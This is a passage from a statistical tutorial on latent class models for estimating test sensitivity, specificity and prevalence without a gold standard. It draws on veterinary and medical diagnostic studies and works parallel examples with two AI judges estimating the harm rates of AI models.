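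The Rift Valley fever model also had two extra unknowns, which allowed the tests' errors to be correlated among infected and among uninfected animals. That makes 19 unknowns, still far fewer than 39. However, Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005) show in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* that a model without conditional independence is not identified, and that adding tests or populations does not fix this. This is because, with two tests, every population lies on one straight line inside the tetrahedron. Four numbers describe a line in three dimensions, and each population adds one more, its position on the line. Thirteen districts therefore determine at most 17 numbers, and the priors have to supply the other two. Counting cells does not reveal this shortage, so the online guide *Multiple populations* wrongly lists three populations as enough for two correlated tests. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues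 (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, advise against ever including correlated errors in a two-test model.

### Reasons to doubt constant accuracy

A test's sensitivity depends on which infected animals are tested. An earlier evaluation had put the sensitivity of a Rift Valley fever ELISA at 96.3%, and de Bronsvoort and colleagues suggest that their lower figure better reflects natural infections, which vary in dose and stage. The manufacturer of a kit for *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that New Zealand is trying to eradicate, had reported a sensitivity of 95.7%, based on 23 visibly ill calves. Marquetoux, Vignes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, estimated 72.8% among cattle that the eradication programme had sent to slaughter, many of which had no symptoms. They used a stricter cut-off than the manufacturer recommends,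 which would also lower the sensitivity.

A test's accuracy can also depend on how recently the animals were infected. Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, note that the antibodies these tests detect seem to last only 6 to 12 months. A district with a recent outbreak would then have both higher prevalence and more infections that are easy to detect, so accuracy and prevalence can change together.

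de Bronsvoort and colleagues checked the assumption by fitting the model separately to each region and each age group. The ELISA's estimated sensitivity was 91% in young cattle, 94% in adults and 86% in old cattle, and PRNT80's was 79%, 75% and 85%. They took the similar results and overlapping intervals as support for constant accuracy. This is weak evidence, because intervals about 30 points wide could overlap even if the true sensitivities differed by 20 points. PRNT80's estimated false-positive rate also rose from 1.5% in young and adult cattle to 4.2% in old ones. And each separate fit still assumed that accuracy was the same in all the districts it compared, so it could not show whether the tests behaved differently near the dam.

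*Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination*, a study of bovine tuberculosis in Northern Ireland, used the same kind of check. It treated ten administrative areas as populations, then refitted the model within groups defined by risk factors such as age at death.

### Whose sensitivity the model estimates

Toft and colleagues simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between two populations and fitted the model that assumes the same sensitivity in both. The estimate was biased towards the sensitivity in the population with more disease, because that population supplied most of the infected animals.

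Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009) examined this result with formulas and further simulations in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*. They found that the estimated sensitivity is a weighted mean of the two true sensitivities if one of the tests never gives a false positive. If both tests give false positives, the estimate is either higher or lower than both true values, and the estimates of the prevalences and the other test's false-positive rate are also wrong.

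For example, models A and B have harm rates of 2% and 20%. Suppose judge 1 catches 80% of harmful outputs from model A but only 60% from model B, and judge 2 is equally accurate on both. Model B produced 200 of the 220 harmful outputs, so the estimate of judge 1's sensitivity should be close to 60%.

If we know that judge 2 never flags a harmless output, we can use its flags as a sample of harmful outputs. It flags 15 outputs from model A and 150 from model B, and judge 1 catches 12 (80%) and 90 (60%) of these. Overall, judge 1 catches 102 of 165, or 61.8%, which is the mean of the two rates weighted by the number of flagged outputs from each model.

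With judge 2's actual false-positive rate of 4%, the latent class model can fit model A's counts in another way. Judge 1 caught 12 of the 15 harmful outputs that judge 2 flagged there, which is too many for a sensitivity of about 60%. The latent class model accounts for this by counting some of judge 2's false flags as harmful outputs that judge 1 missed. This raises model A's estimated harm rate and lowers judge 2's estimated false-positive rate to 3.4%. The same lower rate applies to model B, so the latent class model also counts more of judge 2's flags there as harmful outputs that judge 1 missed. This lowers judge 1's estimated sensitivity to 58.2%, below both true values. The estimated harm rates are 2.8% for model A and 20.7% for model B.

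If judge 1 instead catches 60% of model A's harmful outputs and 80% of model B's, every estimation error reverses direction. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 81.8%, and the estimated harm rates are 1.4% for model A and 19.5% for model B.

When only one judge's sensitivity varies, the exact solution is

estimated sensitivity = S_B + (S_B − S_A) / (R − 1),

where S_A and S_B are the judge's true sensitivities on the two models and R is the odds of harm on model B divided by the odds on model A. In this example, R is 0.25 / 0.0204 = 12.25, so the estimate passes model B's value by about a eleventh of the difference between the two. The formula reconciles the two papers. When the harm rates are far apart, the estimate is close to the sensitivity in the population with more disease, as Toft and colleagues found, but slightly beyond it, as Branscum and colleagues found.

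The overshoot grows quickly as the rates get closer together. If model A's harm rate were 10%, R would be 2.25 and the estimate would be 44%, far below the true values of 80% and 60%. In this case the error would at least be detectable, because judge 2's estimated false-positive rate would be −4.1%, which is impossible.

### When both judges change

Two judges may well find the same model's outputs difficult. The table gives the closed-form results when both judges are less accurate on model B. It uses exact proportions, so there is no sampling noise, and the true harm rates are always 2% and 20%.

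| Estimate | Same accuracy on both models | Sensitivities fall to 0.60 and 0.55 on B | False-positive rates double on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 2.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Harm rate, model B | 20.0% | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity, judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity, judge 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate, judge 1 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| False-positive rate, judge 2 | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

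Lower sensitivities on model B mainly distort the estimate for model A, even though the judges' sensitivities on model A are unchanged. The latent class model estimates the sensitivities almost entirely from model B, which implies that the judges jointly catch about 30% of harmful outputs. On model A they jointly catch 60%, which produces 12 of its 14 joint flags. At a rate of 30%, the same joint flags imply about 42 harmful outputs rather than 20. Model B then looks five times as harmful as model A instead of ten times.

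If the judges do better on model B than on model A, the error reverses. With sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.55 on model A and 0.80 and 0.75 on model B, the estimated harm rates are 1.0% for A and 19.3% for B. A developer would believe the safer model is half as harmful as it really is.

Higher false-positive rates on model B cause a different error, because model A's outputs determine the estimates of those rates. Judge 1 flags only 6.5% of model A's outputs, so its estimated false-positive rate cannot exceed 6.5%. Its true rate on model B is now 10%, and it flags 240 of model B's outputs. The latent class model can explain only about 31 of these as false positives and attributes the other 209 to harmful outputs. But both judges flag only 126 of the same outputs, so the estimates imply that model B produced many harmful outputs and that each judge missed many of them. The estimated sensitivities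 fall, although the true ones have not changed. With lower sensitivities, the outputs of model A that both judges flagged imply more harmful outputs, so its estimated harm rate rises by half.

As in the tuberculin study, the estimates reproduce the counts exactly, so a good fit doesn't rule out this problem. A third population can expose it, because constant accuracy requires all three points to lie on one line in the tetrahedron. Suppose a model C had a harm rate of 10% and the judges were as accurate on it as on model A. Analysing A with C would give a harm rate of 2% for model A, while analysing A with B would give 4.2% if the sensitivities had fallen on B. The disagreement would show that something was wrong, but not which model differed from the others. Denwood and colleagues argue that studies should pay more attention to such checks and point to free software that includes some.

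### Letting accuracy vary

One remedy is to give each population its own error rates, but this adds unknowns. If both judges' sensitivities may differ between models A and B, there are eight unknowns and still only six free numbers. Splitting the data further does not help by itself. *Accuracy varying with covariate*, a course chapter that uses pregnancy tests in cows, explains that if one test's accuracy varies between two groups, the split adds three free numbers but also three unknowns. When sensitivities differ and neither test is free of false positives, the only solution Branscum and colleagues know of is to use prior information on at least two parameters.

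The two false-positive rates are a good choice for those parameters. If we know them, we can solve each population separately:

odds of harm = (flag rate 1 − F1) × (flag rate 2 − F2) / c,

where F1 and F2 are the false-positive rates and c is the covariance of the verdicts in that population. With sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.55 on model B, this gives 0.11 × 0.102 / 0.0449 = 0.25, which is a harm rate of 20%. For model A it gives 2%. The sensitivities can differ as much as they like, because the formula does not require them to be equal.

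But small errors in the false-positive rates matter a lot when harm is rare, as they do in the correction for a single judge. If we assumed rates of 5.5% and 4.4% instead of 5% and 4%, model A's estimated harm rate would be 1.0%, half the true rate, and model B's would be 18.7%.

A population with no disease is a natural place to measure a test's false-positive rate, since every positive result there is false. Marquetoux and colleagues used beef cattle thought to be almost free of *Mycoplasma bovis* to inform the ELISA's false-positive rate, and estimated it at 0.1%. Without this information, their estimate for cattle from affected herds was 2.3%. Recovered animals still have antibodies, so their positive results are false if the target is current infection and correct if it is past exposure. Clean herds contain no recovered animals, so they can't be used to measure how often this kind of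 error occurs. Similarly, a judge's false-positive rate on harmless answers to everyday prompts could be misleading about its rate on harmless answers to dangerous-sounding prompts.

### Malaria tests in children with and without fever

A third independent test is a better source of information than priors. With three tests, each population supplies enough degrees of freedom to estimate its own test accuracies. In *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (2012), Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues analysed 3,317 blood samples from a household survey in São Tomé and Príncipe, using results from a rapid test, microscopy and PCR, which detects the parasite's DNA. They grouped people by age and fever.

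The counts alone suggest that microscopy was not equally sensitive in all four groups.

| Group | Samples | Positive on rapid test and PCR | Of these, positive by microscopy | Positive on rapid test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, no fever | 495 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 28 (5.7%) |
| Under five, fever | 241 | 24 | 22 (92%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Five or older, no fever | 1,609 | 49 | 40 (82%) | 19 (1.2%) |
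| Five or older, fever | 972 | 100 | 98 (98%) | 19 (2.0%) |

Gonçalves and colleagues compared models using the deviance information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than 10 is usually decisive. The model with constant accuracy had 10 unknowns and scored 196.8. It also failed a separate test of whether it could plausibly have produced the data. An unrestricted model had 28 unknowns, as many as there were free numbers in the data, and scored 130.3.

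The best of the five models was between these two, with 20 unknowns and a score of 120.6. It kept the false-positive rates of microscopy and PCR the same in all groups, gave three of the groups the same prevalence, and let everything else vary. With flat priors, microscopy's estimated sensitivity was 45% in young children without fever and 97% in older people with fever. Estimated malaria prevalence was 3.2% in people aged five or older without fever and 10.4% in the other three groups.

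The priors still affected the sensitivity estimates where infections were few. At a prevalence of 10.4%, the 495 young children without fever would include only about 51 infections. Microscopy's estimated sensitivity in that group was 45% with priors that were sceptical about the tests, 67% with optimistic ones and 51% with the researchers' own. The prevalence estimate stayed between 10.2% and 10.5%.

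Keter, Lynen and colleagues' simulation of tuberculosis tests in people with and without HIV, in *Implications of covariate induced test dependence on the diagnostic accuracy*, supports this approach. Models that let accuracy differ with HIV status gave consistent estimates, while models that ignored the difference gave biased ones. With five tests instead of three, even a model that treated everyone as one population performed well.

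### Populations with the same mix of cases

Researchers with only two tests can try to keep each test's accuracy the same across populations by choosing populations that have the same mix of infected animals and the same mix of uninfected ones. The Rift Valley fever study sampled the same three age groups in every herd. Even if PRNT80 gives more false positives in old cattle, a similar age mix keeps its average false positive rate similar across districts. Matching does not make the tests independent, though, because if both do worse on old cattle, their errors will be correlated within every district.

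*Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, gives reasons for its choice of populations. It compared animals from pastoralist and other communities, which were known to differ in prevalence. The animals were mostly of the same indigenous or mixed breeds, sampling over two and a half years would even out seasonal effects, and the laboratories used common protocols and reagents. These reasons are sensible, but they do not rule out differences in how recently the animals were infected.

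Splitting animals by an earlier test result is riskier. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* compared bacterial culture with a DNA test in slaughtered Italian cattle and buffaloes, and defined its populations by species and by whether the animals had already tested positive for antibodies. This should produce very different prevalences, but infected animals without antibodies may be at an earlier stage of infection, when they may carry more or fewer bacteria. The equivalent for AI outputs would be to split one model's answers by whether a keyword filter had flagged them. The flagged answers would have a higher harm rate, but the harmful ones among them would also be the easiest to recognise, so both judges would probably have a higher sensitivity on the flagged answers than on the unflagged ones.

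## Two COVID-19 tests in three groups of people

Researchers can also define populations by something they know before testing, such as why a person wants a test. Hartnack, Nilius and colleagues (2023) did this in *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, using data from a COVID-19 testing centre at a university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Between January and March 2021, 1,462 adults had both a rapid antigen test, which detects viral proteins, and a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. Some came because they had symptoms, some because they had been in contact with an infected person, and some for other reasons, such as needing a travel certificate.

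| Result | Symptoms | Exposed | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 81 | 3 | 8 |
| Only antigen positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only PCR positive | 35 | 4 | 10 |
| Neither positive | 993 | 52 | 274 |
| Total | 1,110 | 59 | 293 |

The published table has 247 in place of 274, but its column total of 293 and the study's total of 1,462 both require 274.

An earlier analysis of these data treated PCR as correct and estimated the antigen test's sensitivity at 65%, because the test was positive in 92 of the 141 people with a positive PCR result. Hartnack and colleagues did not assume that PCR is always right, and they estimated the sensitivity at 82.7%. Like the Rift Valley fever researchers, they used a Bayesian latent class model, which consists of a likelihood, a set of priors and a method for combining them.

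### The likelihood

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under one particular set of parameter values. Here there are seven unknowns: three prevalences, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. Any choice of these seven values predicts the share of each group that falls into each of the four cells, by the same formulas as in the tuberculin study. If a group's predicted shares are p1 to p4 and its observed counts are n1 to n4, the probability of the counts is proportional to

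p1^n1 × p2^n2 × p3^n3 × p4^n4.

This is the multinomial likelihood. It works like the probability of a series of throws of a loaded four-sided die, with one throw per person. The three groups contain different people, so we multiply their likelihoods.

We can use the likelihood to compare explanations for the 49 people who tested positive only on PCR. One is that PCR is perfect and the antigen test misses 35% of infections. Another is that the antigen test misses no infections and PCR gives false positives in 3.6% of uninfected people.

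| Positive on PCR only | Observed | Expected if antigen misses 35% | Expected if PCR has 3.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 35 | 40.3 | 36.8 |
| Exposed | 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Other reasons | 10 | 6.3 | 10.2 |

Missed infections should be more common in groups where infection is more common, while false positives should occur at about the same rate in every group. The PCR-only rate was 3.2% among people with symptoms and 3.4% among people who came for other reasons, although infection was much more common in the first group. With best-fitting values for each explanation, the observed counts are about eight times as probable under the false-positive explanation as under the missed-infection explanation.

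### The priors

The usual prior for a quantity between 0 and 100% is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) gives equal probability to every value. Raising a or b has the same effect as adding imaginary observations, which makes it easy to judge how strong a prior is.

Hartnack and colleagues used a Beta(1, 1) prior for six of the unknowns. For PCR's specificity they used Beta(34.2, 1.3), which peaks at 99% and puts 95% of its probability above 90%. This prior has about as much influence as data from 33 uninfected people, nearly all of them negative on PCR. That is weak compared with the study's own data, which included about 1,350 uninfected people.

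By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a set of parameter values after seeing the data, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If specificity were the only unknown and we knew who was infected, we could find its posterior by adding the test counts to the prior's parameters. For example, if 20 of 1,000 people known to be uninfected were positive on PCR, the posterior for specificity would be Beta(34.2 + 980, 1.3 + 20), with an average of 97.9%.

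### Sampling the posterior

Because nobody knows who was infected, simple addition can't give the posterior for the seven unknowns, and it has no convenient formula. Hartnack and colleagues drew a large sample from the posterior with a program called JAGS (Just Another Gibbs Sampler). A Gibbs sampler draws one unknown at a time, holding the rest at their current values, and cycles through them many thousands of times. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe a version that is easy to follow because it treats each person's infection status as one more unknown.

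Suppose the current values are the final estimates from the Bern study. A person with symptoms who is positive on PCR only could be an infected person whom the antigen test missed, with probability 0.087 × 0.173 × 0.985 = 0.0148. Or they could be an uninfected person with a false positive on PCR, with probability 0.913 × 0.999 × 0.023 = 0.0210. The chance of infection is therefore 0.0148 / 0.0358, or 41%. For someone who came for other reasons, it is 23%.

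The sampler labels each of the 35 people with symptoms in this cell as infected with probability 41%, and does the same for every other cell using other probabilities. Suppose that, among people with symptoms, it labels 15 of these 35 as infected, along with all 81 who were positive on both tests and nobody else. This group then has 96 infected and 1,014 uninfected people, so the sampler draws a new prevalence for it from Beta(97, 1,015), which centres on 8.7%. It draws new error rates from their own beta distributions in the same way, then uses the new values to label everyone again.

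After enough rounds, the draws follow the posterior distribution. The EM algorithm in the tuberculin section has the same two steps, but it carries forward the best values instead of random draws, so it ends with a single answer rather than a range. Researchers discard the early rounds and run several chains from different starting points. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between the chains with the variation within them, and a value well above 1 means the chains have not yet reached the same distribution. Hartnack and colleagues checked this statistic and plots of the draws. The median of the remaining draws is the estimate, and the credible interval is a range that contains 95% of them.

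### The estimates

| Quantity | Median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen sensitivity | 82.7% | 66.8–100% |
| Antigen specificity | 99.9% | 99.6–100% |
| PCR sensitivity | 98.5% | 94.8–100% |
| PCR specificity | 97.7% | 96.1–99.7% |
| Prevalence, symptoms | 8.7% | 6.6–11.2% |
| Prevalence, exposed | 8.9% | 1.8–17.7% |
| Prevalence, other reasons | 3.9% | 1.6–7.2% |

Of the 49 people positive on PCR only, the model classifies about 30 as PCR false positives and the rest as infections that the antigen test missed. That is why its estimate of the antigen test's sensitivity is much higher than 65%. The estimate changed little with the priors, staying between 82.7% and 85.3% over seven alternative sets.

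The interval for that sensitivity is very wide, and three of the intervals reach 100%, because the prevalences are close together. Applied to the two larger groups, the formulas from the tuberculin section give sensitivities of 102% for the antigen test and 105% for PCR. The Bayesian model cannot give impossible values because its priors cover only 0 to 100%, so its draws cluster near 100% instead. This is convenient, but it can hide a sign that an assumption has failed.

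There is good reason to suspect that the antigen test's sensitivity differs between groups. Among people positive on PCR, the antigen test was positive in 70% of those with symptoms (81 of 116) but in only 44% of those who had come for other reasons (8 of 18). If PCR never gave a false positive, the antigen test would be less sensitive in people without symptoms. Hartnack and colleagues acknowledge that constant sensitivity is questionable, since people with symptoms may carry more virus, and that this may affect the antigen test more than PCR. A model with a perfect PCR test and a different antigen sensitivity in each group makes the counts about twice as probable as the false-positive explanation does, though it has more adjustable values.

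The 2.3% false-positive rate for PCR may therefore come from the assumption that the antigen test is equally sensitive in everyone. This rate can be checked without a gold standard, because a test's positive rate in any population should be at least about as high as its false-positive rate. If the same laboratory had tested a large group and found, say, 0.5% positive on PCR, a false-positive rate of 2.3% would be impossible. The Bern data cannot rule it out, because the lowest PCR positive rate in any of the groups was 6.1%.

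### What a third group adds

With S populations, there are 3S free counts and 4 + S unknowns. Two populations give six of each, which leaves no free counts to test the assumptions. Each additional population adds three free counts and only one unknown.

| Populations | Free counts | Unknowns | Counts to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| S | 3S | 4 + S | 2S − 4 |

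If each test has the same accuracy in all three populations, the third population's point must lie on the line through the other two, and its two spare counts provide two checks of this.

We can do this check by hand, because the share of people in any cell, or any sum of cells, changes linearly with prevalence. If models A, B and C have harm rates of 2%, 20% and 10%, then C's harm rate is 8/18, or about 0.44, of the way from A's to B's. If each judge is equally accurate on all three models, then each judge's flag rate and the rate of joint flags for C should also be about 0.44 of the way from A's to B's.

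| Share of outputs | Model A | Model C | Model B | Position of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 flags | 6.50% | 12.50% | 20.00% | 0.44 |
| Judge 2 flags | 5.42% | 11.10% | 18.20% | 0.44 |
| Both flag | 1.40% | 6.18% | 12.16% | 0.44 |

Requiring these three positions to be equal gives the two checks. Suppose judge 2 has a sensitivity of only 0.55 on model C. Judge 2's flag rate on that model falls to 9.1% and the joint rate to 4.6%, so the three positions become 0.44, 0.29 and 0.30. The points no longer lie on a line, so we know at least one judge's accuracy differs between models.

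The check needs a lot of data, though. With 1,000 outputs from each model, a test at the 5% level would detect this 20-point drop in sensitivity in only about four studies out of ten. With 10,000 from each, it would almost always detect the drop.

In the Bern data, the third group gives the model two spare degrees of freedom, but the check has almost no power to detect a fault in it. On a scale where the "other reasons" group is at 0 and the symptoms group is at 1, the exposed group is at 0.47 according to the antigen test and 1.33 according to PCR. Only 59 people were in the exposed group, so the standard errors of these positions are at least 0.66 and 0.98, too large for the difference to be good evidence against the model.

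### Why constant dependence leaves no trace

Even a perfect result on this check would support only the assumption of constant accuracy, not the assumption that the two tests err independently. Independence is doubtful here because the laboratory ran both tests on material from the same nasal swab. A poor swab with very little virus on it could cause both tests to miss the infection.

To allow for this, we can add a conditional covariance for each true status. Let e1 be the covariance among infected people and e0 the covariance among uninfected people. Dendukuri and Joseph write the probabilities for an infected person as follows:

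- both tests positive: S1 × S2 + e1
- only test 1 positive: S1 × (1 − S2) − e1
- only test 2 positive: (1 − S1) × S2 − e1
- neither positive: (1 − S1) × (1 − S2) + e1

A positive covariance moves people from the two cells where the tests disagree to the two where they agree, without changing either test's sensitivity. The same formulas apply to uninfected people, with F1, F2 and e0. A covariance has an upper limit because no cell can have a negative probability. For infected people, the limit is the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, so for judges with sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.75 it is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

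If both covariances are the same in every population, there are 6 + S unknowns. Three populations then give nine free counts for nine unknowns, but these counts don't determine the unknowns, just as the counts from thirteen districts didn't in the Rift Valley fever study. Johnson and Hanson proved in their published comment on Gustafson's paper that no number of populations is enough.

Every population lies on the line between the uninfected end and the infected end, with or without covariances, because the covariances affect only where the two ends are. If the tests are independent given infection status, the ends must be the two points where the line meets the surface of independence. Otherwise, they can be anywhere on the line, as long as all the populations are between them. We can then move either end and adjust the prevalences to compensate without changing the predicted counts.

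Suppose the model with independent errors gives a population a prevalence of π. Put the new uninfected end at the point on the line where π is u, and the new infected end where π is v. The population's new prevalence is then

(π − u) / (v − u).

Each test's new false-positive rate is F + G × u, its new sensitivity is F + G × v, and the new covariances are

e0 = u(1 − u) × G1 × G2

e1 = v(1 − v) × G1 × G2.

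Any u from 0 to the lowest prevalence works, as does any v from the highest prevalence to 1. The table shows three solutions for models A, C and B that predict identical counts. The second uses u = 0 and v = 0.5, and the third uses u = 0.01 and v = 1.

| Quantity | Independent errors | Shared misses | Shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model A | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Harm rate, model C | 10.0% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
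| Harm rate, model B | 20.0% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| Sensitivity, judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity, judge 2 | 0.75 | 0.395 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate, judge 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.75% |
| False-positive rate, judge 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.71% |
| Covariance, harmful outputs | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Covariance, harmless outputs | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

In the second solution, each judge misses more than half of the harmful outputs, and the two judges mostly miss the same ones. We could not tell this solution from the first even with a million outputs from each model or a hundred more models.

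Comparing degrees of freedom with parameters doesn't reveal this, because two of the third population's three free counts are predictable from the other two populations. According to Jones and colleagues, researchers commonly believe that a model is identified if it has at least as many degrees of freedom as parameters, although Goodman showed in 1974 that this is false. Gustafson, who had tried to fit the three-population model "without much success", wrote in his reply that he had been unsure whether it was identified until he saw Johnson and Hanson's proof.

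The proof also undermines one of the Bern study's conclusions. Hartnack and colleagues reported no evidence of dependence between the tests because the credible intervals for the covariances included zero. But the data cannot determine these covariances, so the intervals depend on the priors and the covariances' upper limits. At the estimated sensitivities of 82.7% and 98.5%, the covariance among infected people could not exceed 0.012. The published estimates from a model that included this covariance also used a prior that put PCR's sensitivity almost certainly above 90%.

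If one infected person in five gave a swab with too little virus for either test to detect, the prevalences would be 10.9%, 11.1% and 4.9% instead of 8.7%, 8.9% and 3.9%. PCR's sensitivity would be 79% and the antigen test's 66%. All twelve predicted counts would not change.

### What does not depend on independence

Sliding the ends stretches and shifts all the harm rates together, through (π − u) / (v − u). Every solution in the table puts the three models in the same order, A, C, B, with model C's harm rate 0.44 of the way from A's to B's. With three or more populations, we can therefore compare differences between harm rates. Here, the difference between C and B is 1.25 times the difference between A and C, whatever the covariances are.

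Ratios of the harm rates themselves are less reliable. Model B's rate is ten times model A's in the first two solutions and 19 times in the third. If the judges share misses but not false alarms, the uninfected end does not move, so the ratio between any two harm rates is correct. If they also share false alarms, the ratio is wrong, and the error is greatest for the safest models. A 0.5% covariance between the judges on harmless outputs halved model A's estimated harm rate.

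One judge alone would give us the order of the harm rates and the ratios of their differences, because its flag rate rises linearly with the harm rate. Without independence, the second judge only lets us check whether accuracy is constant.

Johnson and Hanson point out that two populations are enough to fix the ends if we know their prevalences. They add that the ends can't move much if one population is almost entirely uninfected and another almost entirely infected. We can also use a hierarchical model, which treats the populations as a random sample from a larger collection whose prevalences follow a beta distribution. *Multiple populations* illustrates this with 18 dairy herds. The model estimates the average prevalence and how much the herds vary instead of 18 separate prevalences, so it has six unknowns for 54 free counts.

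Johnson and Hanson report that a hierarchical model can give correct estimates in the long run even with correlated errors, because a large enough sample of herds will include some where almost no animals are diseased and some where almost all are. If such herds are rare, the sample might have to be extraordinarily large. A developer with five AI models, all with harm rates below 5%, would be much worse off.

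### Priors on the covariances

Statisticians disagree about what to do when the tests' errors may be correlated and nothing fixes their error rates. Dendukuri and Joseph put priors on the covariances and accept wider intervals. Their example is *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Canada. A stool examination found it in 40 of them (25%), while a blood test was positive in 125 (77%). With only one population, there are three free counts for seven unknowns.

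The missing information came from specialists at McGill University, who gave a plausible range for each test.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Stool examination | 7–47% | 89–99% |
| Blood test | 63–92% | 31–96% |

Dendukuri and Joseph turned these ranges into beta distributions. They had no information on the covariances, so they gave equal probability to every value between zero and the upper limit. They had reason to expect some correlation, because a heavy infection puts more parasites under the microscope and may also affect the blood test. They also fitted a second model, in which each person has an unobserved "intensity" that raises or lowers the accuracy of both tests.

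| Model | Estimated prevalence | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76% | 52–91% |
| Covariances | 85% | 54–99% |
| Intensity | 82% | 52–98% |

Setting both covariances to their maximum raised the estimated prevalence to 91% in the covariance model and 95% in the intensity model. The results also depended on which experts supplied the prior. The covariance model's interval was 53–99% with a prior from specialists who thought the blood test had poor specificity, and 76–99% with a prior from optimists. Dendukuri and Joseph say that the priors would influence the results even with infinite data, and that "any extrapolation to the truth involves a leap of faith".

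*Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* (Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, 2010) looks for a sample size that would narrow the uncertainty about *Strongyloides* prevalence to an interval 10 points wide. With these two tests, even an infinite sample could not do this, and the best a finite sample could achieve was an interval about 30 points wide. A third independent test would make the model identified and the required sample finite, but if two of the three tests are correlated, the required sample can become infinite again.

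### A false model or an unidentified one

Gustafson asked whether the identified model might still be the better choice. His first comparison left out correlation. He simulated studies of 2,000 people in two groups whose prevalences differed by seven points. With flat priors, the two-population model had a typical error of 6.4 points in the average prevalence. With a rough prior that each test was right about 82% of the time, its typical error was only 2.1 points. A model that ignored the grouping, and so was not identified, had a typical error of 1.9 points with the same prior, so the prior mattered much more than identification.

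That prior happened to suit the simulated tests, whose sensitivities and specificities were between 75% and 90%. In a second setting, where one specificity was only 65%, the same prior led to errors of about 7 points in both models. The models' 80% credible intervals contained the true prevalence in only 4% and 6% of the studies. In another published comment, Joseph questioned whether such priors were rough, since 95% of the probability lies between 66% and 96%. He recommended reporting results for a range of priors, from pessimistic to optimistic.

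In his second comparison, Gustafson simulated two tests whose errors had the same correlation in infected and uninfected people, and fitted two models. One assumed independent errors, so it was identified but wrong whenever the correlation was above zero. The other allowed correlated errors, with a prior that made a correlation of 0.25 a quarter as likely as zero, and had flat priors for everything else. The estimation errors below are in percentage points of prevalence, and a well-calibrated 80% interval should contain the true prevalence in 80% of studies.

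| Correlation between errors | Typical error, independence model | Typical error, covariance model | Interval contains truth, independence model | Interval contains truth, covariance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 72% | 93% |
| 0.125 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 4% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0% | 23% |

Gustafson's text and the note to his table give different test accuracies, so it is unclear what kind of test these figures describe.

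The independence model was false, but its estimate was closer to the truth than the covariance model's at every correlation he tried. Its advantage had almost disappeared at a correlation of 0.25, which for judges with sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.75 is a covariance of 0.043, less than a third of the maximum. But its intervals were only 7 points wide on average and, at a correlation of 0.125, nearly always missed the true value. The covariance model's intervals were 20 to 23 points wide and missed it less often, though at a correlation of 0.25 they still missed it three times out of four.

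Whether to use the independence model depends on how people will use the result. Someone who needs a single estimate and has no information about the tests' accuracy may do better with this model if the correlation is small. Someone who needs to know whether a harm rate could be above some limit should not trust its interval. More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

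Johnson and Hanson thought the comparison was too pessimistic about the covariance model, because real studies usually have some information about the tests. In their group's simulations, the covariance model needed moderately precise priors on at least two parameters. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 made little practical difference, but with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 and less accurate tests, the independence model "could be disastrous". Nobody has much experience with how strongly two AI judges' errors correlate on a new set of prompts, so a confident prior would be hard to justify for them.

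### Whether a poor fit reveals dependence

Many researchers fit the independence model first and add covariances only if it fits badly. With two tests, this approach cannot detect a constant covariance, as the proof shows. With four or more tests, the data contain enough free counts that a poor fit could in principle reveal a violation of independence.

In practice it often does not. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (2016) simulated studies based on three real examples and found that the usual goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect important violations at typical sample sizes. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) ran a much larger simulation of 504,000 data sets, with sample sizes of 500, 2,000 and 5,000. Each data set had results from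 four tests, but only tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors, and only among diseased people. They then fitted the independence model to each data set and looked for signs of misfit.

The most common tool is a plot of residual correlations, the differences between the correlation observed for each pair of tests and the correlation the fitted model predicts. The other tools compare observed and expected counts.

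| Finding | Residual correlations | Likelihood-ratio test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit somewhere | 74.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Dependence between tests 1 and 2 (correct) | 12.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
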